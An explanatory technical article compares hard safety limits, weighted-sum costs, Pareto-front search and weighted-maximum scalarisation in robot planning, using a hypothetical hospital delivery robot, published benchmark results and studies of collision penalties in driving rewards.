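# Safety as a hard limit or as a weighted cost in robot planning: how each works, how Pareto-front search is used, and how each fails

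## The planning problem and three ways to state safety in it

A robot planner is a program that works out what a robot should do before the robot does it. It takes a description of the robot, its surroundings and a goal, then searches for a plan, which can be a list of actions, a path through space, or both. Usually many plans reach the goal. They differ in how long they take, how much battery they use and how likely they are to hurt somebody, and improving one of these often worsens another. For example, a delivery robot that cuts through a crowded corridor arrives sooner but is more likely to bump into someone.

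Engineers have three standard ways to include safety in such a problem. They can set a safety limit that every plan must meet. They can give risk a weight and add it to the other costs. Or they can compute the whole set of best available trade-offs, known as the Pareto front, and let someone pick from it. The choice affects which plans the robot can carry out, and each approach fails in a different way when the objectives conflict.

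### Task planning and motion planning

Task planning determines which actions to take and in what order. The survey *Integrated Task and Motion Planning* (Garrett, Chitnis and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual set-up. A state is a list of variables and their values, such as where the robot is, what it is holding and whether the pizza is cooked. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can run, and effects, which are the changes it makes. To pick up a book, the robot must be where the book is and have an empty gripper; afterwards, the gripper holds the book. A plan is a sequence of actions in which each action's preconditions hold when it runs and the goal holds at the end. Even the survey's kitchen example, with one robot, one pizza, one book and four locations, has 600 possible states, so task planners generate states as they search instead of listing them all first.

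Motion planning determines how the robot's body moves from one place to the next. A configuration *q* specifies the positions of all the robot's joints or, for a robot on wheels, its position and heading. A function *F*(*q*) equals 1 where the configuration is allowed and 0 where it is not, most often because the robot would be in collision. The planner looks for a continuous path from start to goal along which *F* stays at 1. Most practical methods either sample configurations at random or gradually improve a trial trajectory, and as Garrett and colleagues point out, neither kind can detect that a problem has no solution. If a search finds no path within a minute, there may be no path, or the search may have needed more time. This ambiguity gets worse when safety limits rule out many of the paths.

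The two levels depend on each other. Suppose a robot has to put a pot on a particular burner. The task plan "go to the pot, pick it up, carry it over, put it down" looks fine as a sequence of steps, but if a kettle is on the burner, no choice of grasp or placement will make it work. The robot has to move the kettle first, which requires a different task plan. In a hospital, the obstacle might be a bed parked across a corridor.

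*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026), a dissertation on robots that follow instructions in ordinary language, distinguishes goals about the final state from requirements on how the robot gets there. A goal like "Bring the book to the sofa" specifies only where things end up, so it cannot express a requirement to keep out of some region on the way. Most safety requirements concern the whole course of a plan, so the designer has to supply them separately, as a cost or as a limit.

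### Five routes through a hospital

Delivery robots already carry specimens, medications and equipment at HCA Florida JFK Hospital, according to PYMNTS's *Robots Give Hospitals More Capacity Without Adding Beds*. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) notes that such robots share corridors and elevators with people. In a hypothetical example, one of these robots takes blood samples from a ward to the laboratory and has five routes to choose from. The figures are made up.

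| Route | Seconds per trip | Expected contacts with people per 1,000 trips |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 10 |
| B | 90 | 5 |
| C | 100 | 1 |
| D | 110 | 6 |
| E | 160 | 0.2 |

A contact is any touch between the robot and a person, even a brushed sleeve. "Expected" means the average over many trips. At 50 trips a day, route A averages one contact every two days, and route E about one every hundred days.

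Time and contacts are the two objectives here, the quantities the planner tries to make small. Formally, an objective is a function *c*ᵢ that gives each plan π a number *c*ᵢ(π), the plan's cost on that objective. With *n* objectives a plan has a list of *n* costs:

*C*(π) = (*c*₁(π), …, *c*ₙ(π))

So *C*(A) = (60, 10).

Planners usually build up such numbers leg by leg. *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems* (2025) models a robot in a health facility and gives every move between two locations a congestion risk between 0 and 1, the probability of encountering an obstacle or a member of staff on that leg. These values feed the safety part of a cost with several objectives. Expected counts are a little easier to work with than probabilities because most path search relies on costs that add, and expected counts add exactly along a route. For example, two independent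 legs with a 30 percent chance of one encounter each have 0.6 expected encounters in total, but the chance of at least one encounter is 51 percent, not 60 percent.

### Dominance and the Pareto front

Route D is slower than route B and has more contacts. Nobody who cares only about time and contacts has a reason to take it. In general, a plan π′ dominates a plan π when

*c*ᵢ(π′) ≤ *c*ᵢ(π) for every objective *i*, and *c*ᵢ(π′) < *c*ᵢ(π) for at least one.

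B dominates D (90 against 110 seconds, 5 against 6 contacts), and so does C. Among the other four there is no dominance at all: going from A to B to C to E, each route is slower than the last and has fewer contacts. The Pareto front is the set of costs of all plans that no other plan dominates:

front = { *C*(π) : no plan π′ dominates π }

For the hospital that gives (60, 10), (90, 5), (100, 1) and (160, 0.2), the costs of A, B, C and E.

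The definition of dominance above follows Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Multi objective optimization*, but some robotics papers use different ones. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (Razzaq, Theurkauf and colleagues, 2026) requires the dominating plan to be strictly lower on every objective. A sixth route with 100 seconds and 2 contacts would tie with C on time but have more contacts, so the usual definition would exclude it from the front and the stricter one would keep it. *Multi-Objective Search*, a survey by Salzman, Hernández Ulloa and colleagues (2025), requires only that the dominating plan be no higher on any objective, so two routes with identical costs dominate each other. Exact ties are rare when costs come from continuous quantities such as path length, but common when costs are rounded or several plans have zero contacts. In those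 cases, it is worth checking which definition the software uses.

A plan on the Pareto front is not necessarily safe. Route A is on the front with ten contacts per thousand trips because no route that is at least as fast has fewer. The front also depends on which objectives the designer listed. If D were the only route that avoids the isolation ward, adding infection risk as a third objective would put it back on the front, but a planner that compares only travel time and contacts would already have discarded it.

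### What "hard" means

A hard limit is a bound that a plan must meet to be admissible:

*c*ᵢ(π) ≤ *b*ᵢ

With a hard limit of 5 contacts per 1,000 trips, routes B, C and E are admissible, and the fastest of them is B, at 90 seconds. Route A is 30 seconds faster but exceeds the limit, so it is excluded, and it would be excluded even if it took one second. A limit is "hard" when no gain elsewhere can make up for violating it.

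A soft constraint is a bound that a plan may exceed by taking a penalty. The bound becomes *c*ᵢ(π) ≤ *b*ᵢ + ε, where ε is the size of the overrun, and the planner adds a penalty for ε to the quantity it minimises. If the penalty is 4 seconds for each contact above five, route A scores 60 + 5 × 4 = 80 against B's 90, and the robot takes A. If the penalty is 10 seconds, A scores 110 and the robot again takes B.

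Hard does not mean free of risk. Route B meets the limit, and robots on it will still touch people about five times in a thousand trips. A limit of zero contacts would leave the planner with no route at all, since even E averages 0.2. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) makes the general point that where chance plays a part, the probability of breaking a constraint can rarely be brought down to zero. One response is to put the limit on the probability itself, which makes it a chance constraint. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on humanoid and aerial robots, gives a typical form:

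Pr(the robot stays in the safe set for the whole run) ≥ 1 − δ

With δ set to 0.005 per trip, B passes and A fails, provided that trips with more than one contact are rare. The limit now applies to a probability, but it is still a hard limit.

The vocabulary for safety is confusing. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) sorts safety into three levels. At the top level, the constraint holds at every time step. At the middle level, it holds with a stated probability *p*, and setting *p* to 1 gives the top level. At the bottom level, the method only encourages the robot to respect the constraint, through either a penalty or a limit on an expected total. The limit of five contacts belongs to the bottom level, with the soft constraints, because it bounds an average, yet the planner cannot exceed it to gain speed. The levels describe whether a limit bounds every time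 step, a probability or an average. In planning, "hard limit" means only that the planner cannot exceed the limit in exchange for a gain elsewhere, whichever of these it bounds.

Even a safety limit that applies at every moment holds only within the planner's model. A motion planner that keeps *F*(*q*) at 1 along the whole path rules out collisions with the obstacles on its map, but not with a nurse about to step out of a doorway, who is not on the map. Brunke and colleagues write that safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions built into the problem statement.

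*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints where a single violation would be catastrophic, as with collisions in autonomous driving, but warns that they need accurate models and lead to cautious behaviour. It recommends soft constraints where the constraint expresses a preference or the system can recover from a violation, such as a small overshoot in speed. The hospital robot doesn't fit either case well, because the table records a brushed sleeve and a patient knocked over as one contact each, though the first is recoverable and the second may not be. A careful designer would probably split them into two objectives and put the hard limit on falls.

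### The three formulations side by side

| Formulation | Problem to solve | What the designer supplies | Result for the five routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | minimise *w*₁*c*₁(π) + … + *w*ₙ*c*ₙ(π) | a weight for each objective, before the search | C, if one contact per 1,000 trips counts as 10 seconds |
| Limits | minimise one objective, with *c*ᵢ(π) ≤ *b*ᵢ on the others | a limit value for each of the others, before the search | B, with at most 5 contacts |
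| Pareto front | find every *C*(π) that no other plan dominates | a choice among the plans found, after the search | A, B, C and E |

With that weight the scores are 160 for A, 140 for B, 110 for C, 170 for D and 162 for E. Ten seconds on each of a thousand trips is 10,000 seconds, so by setting the weight to 10 the designer has equated one contact with about two and three-quarter hours of robot travel. Salzman and colleagues observe that a weighted sum requires the designer to know reliably, in advance, how much loss on one objective is acceptable for a gain on another, and that this knowledge is often missing.

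A weighted sum also allows any added risk if the route saves enough time. Suppose a new door cuts route A to 5 seconds. A now scores 105 against C's 110, so the robot switches to A, which has ten times as many contacts. Under the limit of 5, A remains excluded however fast it becomes. A weighted sum also can't select some routes on the front, including B, for any choice of weights, as the next section explains.

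Under the hard limit, the planner returns B, even though C is just ten seconds slower with a fifth of the contacts, a trade many people would accept. It does so because a plan gets no credit for staying further below the bound. B is also exactly at the bound, so a designer who writes "fewer than five" instead of "at most five" gets C.

The designer can also swap the roles by capping the time and minimising contacts. If the laboratory needs its samples within 120 seconds, the planner returns C. Contacts now have no limit, although minimising them looks like putting safety first. With a 65-second deadline, the planner returns A.

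Computing the Pareto front requires no weights or limit beforehand. The front shows that going from B to C adds 10 seconds and removes four contacts per thousand trips, while going from C to E adds 60 seconds and removes 0.8. Neither of the other formulations shows this comparison. However, a person or a rule still has to choose a point on the front. A person can easily do this for a delivery schedule set once a month, but a robot that replans several times a second can't wait for a person and needs a rule.

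The three ways to state safety have different origins. Ehrgott (2012) recounts that textbooks credit the idea behind the Pareto front to the economists Francis Ysidro Edgeworth and Vilfredo Pareto, often dating it to 1896. Salzman and colleagues trace the algorithms that search for the front to work such as Pierre Hansen's from 1980. Limits have been part of motion planning since Tomás Lozano-Pérez formulated it as a search through configuration space with collisions forbidden. Weighted sums suit the standard shortest-path algorithms, such as A\* from 1968, because these minimise a single number. Razzaq and colleagues treat strict ranking, where time matters only between routes with equal contacts, as a separate problem.

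In practice designers mix them. One could apply the limit of five contacts and then compute the front of what is left, which is B, C and E. Nav2, a widely used navigation package for mobile robots, combines a limit with a graded cost in a single map. According to Nav2's *Inflation Layer Parameters*, it places a "lethal" cost around obstacles within the robot's inscribed radius, the radius of the largest circle that fits inside its outline. ROS Wiki's *Inflation Costmap Plugin*, which documents an older version, explains that a robot whose centre came that close would certainly be in collision. Further out the cost falls off exponentially, so a path may pass near an obstacle, but at a higher cost. By default this graded zone has a radius of 0.55 metres and the cost drops by nearly two thirds every ten centimetres. Changing those two settings changes how much room the robot leaves around walls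 and people, but does not change the lethal zone.

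## What a weighted sum can and cannot return

For the hospital robot, with *w* as the weight on contacts, the weighted sum is

score = seconds per trip + *w* × contacts per 1,000 trips

As *w* increases from zero, the robot's choice goes from A straight to C, skipping B, which lies between them on the front.

### Why route B never wins

A scores lower than C when 60 + 10*w* < 100 + *w*, which means *w* below 4.44. C scores lower than E when 100 + *w* < 160 + 0.2*w*, which means *w* below 75. D cannot win, because B and C dominate it. For B, two comparisons settle the matter:

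- A beats B when 60 + 10*w* < 90 + 5*w*, so whenever *w* is below 6.
- C beats B when 100 + *w* < 90 + 5*w*, so whenever *w* is above 2.5.

A beats B at any weight below 6, and C beats B at any weight above 2.5, so the planner never returns B. It returns A at weights below 4.44, C between 4.44 and 75, and E above 75. B comes closest to being chosen at 4.44, where A and C tie for the lowest score at 104.4 and B scores 112.2.

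This matters because B is the fastest route within the limit of five contacts. If the laboratory also sets a deadline of 95 seconds, B is the only route that meets both limits. An engineer who runs the planner with hundreds of different weights will see only A, C and E, each of which breaks at least one limit, and may well conclude that no route meets both.

As *w* passes 4.44, contacts drop from ten to one. When a tiny change in weight changes the plan this much, it is a warning sign that the weighted sum may be skipping plans in between. The engineer can then rerun the search with a limit on contacts between the two values. With a limit of nine contacts, minimising time returns B.

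### The geometry

Each route can be plotted as a point, with contacts on the horizontal axis and seconds on the vertical axis. All points with the same score lie on a straight line that slopes downwards, and *w* sets how steep it is. Minimising the score means sliding this line down without tilting it and choosing the last route it touches.

The line for *w* = 4.44 rests on both A and C. At five contacts, it is at 82.2 seconds, 7.8 seconds below B at 90. If the line is tilted either way, it rests on A, C or E and still passes below B. With three objectives, the line becomes a plane, and the same reasoning holds.

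*ParetoChat* (2026), a paper on a chat interface for optimisation, defines the standard terms. A plan on the front is supported if some weighted sum returns it and unsupported if none does. Supported plans lie on the boundary of the convex hull, which in two dimensions has the shape of a rubber band stretched around all the points. A, C and E touch the band on the side nearest the origin, and B is inside it.

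Clawson, Ding and colleagues (2015), in *A bi-criteria path planning algorithm for robotics applications*, distinguish the shapes a Pareto front can have. Where the front is smooth and bulges towards the origin, each weight returns a different point. At a sharp corner, a range of weights returns the same point. Where the front has a dent, making it non-convex, one weight gives the points on either side of the dent the same weighted sum, and the method cannot return any point between them.

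A plan's share of the weight range has little to do with how useful the plan is. In *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation*, Bachtler (2026) assigns each plan the set of weights for which it is optimal and proves, under mild assumptions, that the sets of the supported plans together cover every possible weighting. An unsupported plan's set is empty. If the hospital's two weights are scaled to add to 1 and the contact weight is raised from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, 82 of the 101 settings return A, 17 return C and two return E.

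In problems built from discrete choices, such as paths on a graph, the number of unsupported plans may grow exponentially with the size of the problem, according to *Biobjective optimization with M-convex functions* (2025).

If only long-run averages matter and the robot may switch between plans, the hospital loses nothing when the weighted sum misses B. Sending four trips in nine along A and the other five along C would average five contacts per thousand trips and 82 seconds, which is faster than B for the same number of contacts. For every unsupported plan, some such mixture does better on average. But the people in A's corridor still face ten contacts per thousand trips along A, and a limit that applies to each plan separately rules A out of the mixture.

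### Why robot problems have dents

When two obstacles stand between a robot and its goal, with a gap between them, the robot can go through the gap or around the outside. A path through the gap cannot be gradually bent into a path around the outside without crossing an obstacle, so the paths fall into separate families, called homotopy classes.

Among paths through the gap, the robot can gain a little clearance by accepting a little extra length, until it is driving down the middle. To get more clearance than that, it has to go around, and the length jumps. Each of these two groups of paths has its own trade-off curve, and the Pareto front follows whichever curve is lower. Even if both curves are convex, the front is not convex where it switches from one to the other. A straight line of equal weighted cost can touch both curves at once, and no choice of weights returns the points on the front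 between those two contacts.

Clawson and colleagues tested this on a laser-scanned map of a real test facility, with one threat placed on it. They built a roadmap, a graph of randomly sampled collision-free positions, with 2,048 nodes. They then varied the weights on distance and exposure to the threat, trying more weights where solutions were sparse, and found 35 distinct paths in about 1.75 seconds. However finely they varied the weights, they found no paths in the dents of the Pareto front. A search that tracks how much more exposure a path is allowed found 160 approximate solutions in 0.2 seconds.

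In a more recent experiment, Razzaq and colleagues used a workspace with three families of paths and minimised both path length and exposure to a high-cost region. They ran a weighted-sum planner with 101 different weightings, for 30 seconds each. It returned only short paths through a gap and low-exposure paths over a wall, with no compromises between them. Their own planner, which considers many trade-offs in one search, found paths in all three families in a single 30-second run.

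Gaps can also arise without obstacles. Suppose a trip has two legs, each with an optional detour. The first detour adds 10 seconds and avoids three contacts, and the second adds 5 seconds and avoids one. A weighted-sum planner takes the first detour when *w* is above 3.33 and the second when *w* is above 5, so it never takes the second alone. If the robot has only 5 seconds to spare, taking the second detour alone is the plan with the fewest contacts.

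*An efficient method for multiobjective optimal control* (2009) reports that Mitchell and Sastry, who planned with weighted sums, acknowledged that the method "may fail to detect a feasible path even if one exists". But they had no trouble from non-convexity in their own experiments, and suggested that answers at neighbouring weights could bound the error. The 2009 paper disputes this suggestion because fronts in such problems often have breaks, and it points to dents in a test problem from earlier work. The hospital example supports this objection, since A and C are the answers on either side of the gap, and their costs don't show whether a route exists near 90 seconds and five contacts.

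A weighted sum can return every Pareto-optimal trade-off when the problem is convex, because the Pareto front then has no dents. Path planning around obstacles is usually not convex, so a weighted sum may miss some trade-offs.

### The weighted maximum

Since the trouble comes from straight lines, one remedy is to bend them. Suppose the planner squares both costs before adding them:

score = seconds² + *w* × contacts²

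A now beats B only for *w* below 60, and C beats B only for *w* above 79.2. Between those values, B wins. In *On supportedness-promoting image space transformations in multiobjective optimization*, Neussel and Stein (2026) show that the differentiable transformations guaranteed to keep the front intact and its supported plans supported apply a strictly increasing convex function to each objective separately. Squaring non-negative costs is one such transformation, so the weighted sum can still return A, C and E, and can now return B as well.

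Higher powers bend the lines further. In the limit only the largest weighted cost counts, and the score becomes the weighted maximum, or Chebyshev scalarisation:

score(π) = max( *w*₁*c*₁(π), …, *w*ₙ*c*ₙ(π) )

Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization*, argued for weighted maximization as a general alternative to the weighted sum in robot planning. It needs the same number of weights.

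In the hospital example, time has a weight of 1 and contacts have a weight of *w*. At *w* = 12, the scores are 120 for A, 90 for B, 100 for C, 110 for D and 160 for E, so B is the best choice because its score is the lowest. The two formulas compare as follows over the whole range of weights.

| Route | Weighted sum returns it when *w* is | Weighted maximum returns it when *w* is |
|---|---|---|
| A | below 4.44 | below 9 |
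| B | never | 9 to 20 |
| C | 4.44 to 75 | 20 to 160 |
| D | never | never |
| E | above 75 | above 160 |

The same weight can give different results in the two columns. At *w* = 6, the weighted sum returns C, with one contact, while the weighted maximum returns A, with ten. A designer who switches formulas therefore has to choose the weights again.

The plain maximum has a flaw, which is that it ignores every objective except the largest. Take again the sixth route with 100 seconds and 2 contacts, which C dominates. At *w* = 30 both routes score 100, because time is the larger term for each, and the planner might return the worse one. Wilde and colleagues therefore add a small multiple of the plain sum:

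score(π) = max( *w*₁*c*₁(π), …, *w*ₙ*c*ₙ(π) ) + ρ( *c*₁(π) + … + *c*ₙ(π) )

With ρ = 0.001, C scores 100.101 and the sixth route 100.102, so C wins. ρ has to be small because a large value makes the formula nearly a weighted sum again.

The weighted maximum can reach every plan on the front. For any such plan π\*, setting each weight to 1/*c*ᵢ(π\*) makes all its weighted costs equal 1, so its score, without the small extra term, is 1. Any other plan that scores 1 or less must be no worse than π\* on every objective. Since no plan dominates π\*, that plan must have exactly the same costs. For B, the weights are 1/90 and 1/5, a ratio of 18, which is within the range from 9 to 20.

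The proof in *MORRF∗* (Yi, Goodrich and Seppi, 2015) also uses reciprocal weights, but measures each cost from the best value any plan achieves on that objective. In the hospital example, this reference point is 60 seconds and 0.2 contacts, and B wins when *w* is between about 3.1 and 8.3.

The version without a reference point fails when a cost is zero, since zero has no reciprocal. Adding a fixed positive amount to every cost avoids this. *Optimization Over the Pareto Front of Nonconvex Multi-objective Optimal Control Problems* (2023) also recommends doing this, to spread the resulting plans more evenly along the front.

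### What the maximum costs to compute

Changing the formula adds little computation for planners that adjust a continuous trajectory. Wilde and colleagues introduce one extra variable *t*, require *w*ᵢ*c*ᵢ(π) ≤ *t* for every objective, and minimise *t* plus the tie-breaking term. This adds *n* constraints but does not make an already non-convex problem fundamentally harder.

On a graph, a weighted sum gives each edge a single cost, so the planner can keep only the lowest-cost path to each node, as Dijkstra's algorithm and A\* do. Suppose two paths to the lift lobby have weighted costs of (50, 25) and (30, 40), with time listed first. Their sums are 75 and 70. The second path's total will stay 5 lower however the route continues from the lobby, so the planner can discard the first.

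Under the weighted maximum, the second partial path, with costs (30, 40), also looks better than the first, with costs (50, 25), because its maximum is 40 rather than 50. But if the rest of the trip adds (10, 40) to each, the totals are (60, 65) for the first and (40, 80) for the second, and the first is better because its maximum is 65 rather than 80. The planner therefore has to keep both partial paths, and the number of paths worth keeping can grow exponentially with the size of the graph.

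Wilde and colleagues prove that minimising the largest of a path's weighted cost totals is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm exists only if P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Their proof sets all the weights to 1. The largest total is then at most a limit α exactly when every total is at most α, so a planner that minimises the maximum could also decide whether any path meets several limits at once, a problem already known to be NP-hard.

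The exact algorithm extends Dijkstra's. It stores several paths to each node, discards any path that another path to the same node dominates, and stops when the best-scoring stored path reaches the goal. A faster version keeps at most *b* paths per node and may miss the best answer. On roadmaps with 2,000 nodes and random weights, a limit of 50 paths per node gave scores within 0.1 percent of the best possible. It took about 250 times as long as Dijkstra's algorithm, but under three seconds. Adding an estimate of the remaining distance cut that to less than 35 times as long, or under half a second. With that estimate, even a limit of five paths per node came close to the best score and took almost no extra time.

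Wilde and colleagues tested how much the new formula adds by drawing 200 random weightings for each of four problems and comparing the resulting plans. In the first problem, a robot passes two obstacles. In the second, an autonomous car shares a three-lane road with a human driver and has four objectives: heading, lane position, speed and distance to the other car. The last two use a roadmap of 1,000 nodes, with path length and closeness to obstacles as objectives. One sums closeness along the path, and the other measures it only where the path comes nearest to an obstacle.

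The comparison uses three measures, with costs scaled to a common range. Dispersion is the largest distance from any point on the front to the nearest plan found, so lower is better. Coverage is the share of the cost space dominated by the plans found. The third measure is the number of plans with clearly different costs. Each table cell gives the result for the weighted sum first and the weighted maximum second.

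| Problem in Wilde and colleagues | Dispersion | Coverage | Distinct plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two obstacles | 0.49 / 0.15 | 0.49 / 0.65 | 9 / 17 |
| Driving | 0.52 / 0.28 | 0.95 / 0.97 | 22 / 29 |
| Roadmap, summed closeness | 0.26 / 0.19 | 0.71 / 0.75 | 11 / 40 |
| Roadmap, nearest point | 0.42 / 0.20 | 0.73 / 0.80 | 6 / 10 |

The weighted maximum does better than the weighted sum in every comparison, but the size of the improvement varies widely between measures. In the driving problem, coverage barely changes while dispersion falls by almost half. An engineer who checked only coverage would have missed a large gap in the weighted sum's front. These results all come from simulation, and Wilde and colleagues did not test whether users would want the additional plans.

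### How far off the weighted sum can be

If the weighted maximum is so much harder to compute, perhaps the weighted sum is a good enough substitute. Kalavadia, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization using Large Neighbourhood Search*, work out how bad the substitute can be. Write *S* for the weighted sum and *M* for the weighted maximum under the same weights, leaving out the tie-breaking term. Let π_S be the plan with the lowest *S* and π_M the plan with the lowest *M*. Then

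*M*(π_S) ≤ *S*(π_S) ≤ *S*(π_M) ≤ *n* × *M*(π_M)

The first step holds because the largest of several non-negative terms cannot exceed their sum. The second holds because π_S has the lowest sum. The third holds because *n* terms add up to at most *n* times the largest. So the weighted sum's answer can be worse by a factor of up to *n*, the number of objectives.

Three plans with costs (0, 100), (51, 51) and (100, 0) come close to this worst case. With equal weights of 1, their sums are 100, 102 and 100, so a weighted-sum planner returns one of the extremes. Their maxima are 100, 51 and 100, so the returned plan's maximum is 1.96 times the middle plan's. Changing the weights does not help, because the middle plan is unsupported. In the hospital example, the loss is often milder. At *w* = 12, the weighted sum returns C, whose maximum is 100, compared with 90 for B. The factor compares plans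 by their weighted maximum, so it measures a loss only for a designer who wants that maximum to be low.

Kalavadia and colleagues prove that it is also NP-hard to find the weights that bring the weighted sum's answer as close as possible to the weighted maximum's. Their proof adds one artificial objective for each edge of the graph, which makes every path supported. Choosing the best weights then amounts to choosing the best path, which is the original problem.

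### Repairing a path piece by piece

In the trip with two detours, no single weight makes the planner take only the second detour, but a low weight on the first leg and a high weight on the second does. Varying the weight along the route may therefore find paths that a single weight misses, because a path can be unsupported as a whole even when every piece of it is supported between its own endpoints.

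Kalavadia and colleagues build their search on this. It starts from a quick, rough path and then repeats four steps:

1. Choose a stretch of the path to remove. Five rules compete for this, such as taking the stretch with the highest weighted maximum or one at random, and the search favours rules that have worked well so far.
2. Reconnect the two loose ends with A\*, using a weighted sum with newly chosen weights.
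3. Score the repaired path by the weighted maximum under the designer's original weights, and remember the best path so far.
4. Decide whether to continue from the repaired path. The search always accepts an improvement and sometimes accepts a worse path, so as not to get stuck.

Random repair weights worked for two objectives but poorly for more, so with three objectives the search tries weights near a starting point and moves towards those that lower the score. It stops after a set number of rounds or when it goes too long without improvement. The best path is not guaranteed to break into supported pieces on every graph, but Kalavadia and colleagues found that it commonly does.

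In 2,000 trials with random weights on a 500-node roadmap of a cluttered indoor space, with path length and closeness to obstacles as objectives, the weighted sum produced 15 distinct plans on the front and the repair search produced 52. An exact weighted-maximum search found 69, so the repair search missed about a quarter of them. Both of these searches had a coverage of 0.77, compared with 0.68 for the weighted sum. When risk was added as a third objective, the repair search's advantage over the weighted sum shrank to 53 plans against 37, and coverage of 0.79 against 0.77.

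Speed matters more on larger problems. On the largest maze maps, the exact search took 41.4 seconds on average and the repair search took 9.1, but the repair search's scores were 0.7 percent above the optimum. On the largest maps of a room full of boxes, with three objectives, the exact search took 84.5 seconds and the repair search took 6.9, with scores 2.7 percent above the optimum.

The difference was widest for a simulated robot arm with seven joints, moving from a kitchen counter to the sink. Its objectives were to keep the path short, stay away from the stove top and keep the hand low. Over 25 trials, the exact search averaged 1,048.4 seconds and the repair search averaged 2.7 seconds, with an error of about 1 percent. In these timing tests, Kalavadia and colleagues chose weights that made the objectives roughly equal in size, which generally gives the exact search the most paths to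 consider. The speed-up would probably be smaller with lopsided weights. Even 2.7 seconds is too slow for a robot that replans several times a second.

### The weighted maximum enforces no limit

The weighted maximum can return B, but it sets no hard limit on contacts. Suppose the hospital closes B's corridor and crowding slows C to 115 seconds. At *w* = 12, the scores are 120 for A, 115 for C, 110 for D and 160 for E. The robot takes D, which has six contacts per thousand trips, although C and E are both open and within the limit of five. A weighted sum with the same weight would have returned C.

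The designer also cannot reliably build the limit into the weights. Razzaq and colleagues point out that suitable weights may exist for the best plan within a given limit, but that in general nobody can work them out in advance. In the proof with reciprocal weights, for example, the designer would have to know that the best route within the limit takes 90 seconds before setting the weights to 1/90 and 1/5.

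## Setting the weights and keeping them right

A weight in a weighted sum sets how much of one objective the planner will give up to improve another, even if the designer has never calculated that amount.

### Working out the price

The hospital planner's weight of 10 made one contact with a person count as much as about two and three-quarter hours of robot travel. At *w* = 5, a contact counts half as much, 5,000 seconds or about 83 minutes, and the planner will choose a plan with one more contact if it saves more time than that.

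Any weighted sum has such prices. If the score is *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂, one more unit of *c*₂ adds *w*₂ to the score, and cutting *c*₁ by *w*₂/*w*₁ units cancels it. So

price of one unit of *c*₂ = *w*₂ / *w*₁ units of *c*₁

A planner with a dozen terms has many such weights. The weights on dangers should be converted first, into units that people outside the project can judge. If an hour of robot time costs the hospital 20 dollars, *w* = 5 is equivalent to about 28 dollars per contact. A ward manager can tell whether that is too little for a patient knocked to the floor, but can't judge the number 5 by itself.

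In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues suggest expressing every objective of a self-driving car in money from the start, so that the terms can be added without weights. They point out that governments already price small risks of death, and that the US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life was 11.6 million dollars in 2020. At that value, if one contact in about 420,000 were fatal, the deaths alone would justify the 28 dollars, without counting any injuries.

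Jakob and Blume (2014), in *Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum*, object that converting everything into monetary costs is a weighted sum with particular weights, and that it often forces an artificial redefinition of the goals. Both points are fair, and a sum in dollars also misses unsupported plans, as any weighted sum does. But the planner's weights imply a price even if nobody states it, and stating it lets people dispute it.

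### Prices in published driving rewards

Many driving programs are trained by reinforcement learning, in which the program drives in a simulator by trial and error and adjusts itself to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is usually a weighted sum with the signs reversed, so that progress adds points and collisions subtract them. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers of this kind, ten of them in detail, and calculated what behavior would be acceptable under their rewards.

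They first compared a car that drives well and crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. The comparison was possible for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those gave the car that crashes the higher total. One of the seven was for a racing video game, where this hardly matters. In one reward from 2019, a collision subtracts 10 points, and driving at 5 metres per second adds 5 points every tenth of a second, so 0.2 seconds of driving, or one metre, makes up for the collision. A crash also ends the drive, so the car loses the reward it would have earned later, but this loss is small near the destination.

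For the other two rewards, Knox and colleagues worked out how often the car could crash before staying parked scored higher. One was for crossing an intersection. A successful crossing totals 0.8 points, a crash halfway −10.1, and sitting still until time runs out −1. If *q* is the chance of a crash, driving scores higher than parking when

0.8(1 − *q*) − 10.1*q* > −1

which holds for *q* up to 0.165, or about one crossing in six. As a crossing is only 20 metres long, that is one collision every 0.11 kilometres. The other reward, for driving through a crowd, came out at one collision every 1.02 kilometres. This was the strictest of the nine, and it still tolerated about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as Knox and colleagues estimated for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. At that task's average speed, its penalty for a collision equals about 39 minutes of delay, less than half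 the hospital's price at *w* = 5.

A high penalty could teach a learner that still drives badly never to move. Knox and colleagues argue that this doesn't justify a permanently low penalty, because engineers can start from a program that already drives tolerably, or start with a low penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. All eight teams that described their process had instead adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably, which fits the weights to one learning algorithm and one set of tests.

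Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that most driving rewards still just added their terms together, and that the checks by Knox and colleagues were the only published framework for validating a reward. Some newer rewards have penalties that are just as easy to read. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving and takes away 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, the same as for leaving the road. On these terms alone, a trip scores above zero on average as long as the chance of hitting a pedestrian is below 62.5 percent. The reward also has other terms, and the system may have other safeguards.

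A car trained with a low collision penalty can still crash rarely. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) trains cars among copies of themselves on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Its penalty for a collision at 10 metres per second is at most 2 points, as much as a car earns by reaching eight waypoints, or roughly 40 seconds of driving. Yet its reward is modelled on that of Gigaflow, an earlier system whose developers reported more than 3 million simulated kilometres between collisions or departures from the road. If training finds a way to drive that is both quick and safe, the size of the penalty makes no difference. It matters when speed and safety conflict, and designers most need to know it for those cases.

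### Jumps and drift

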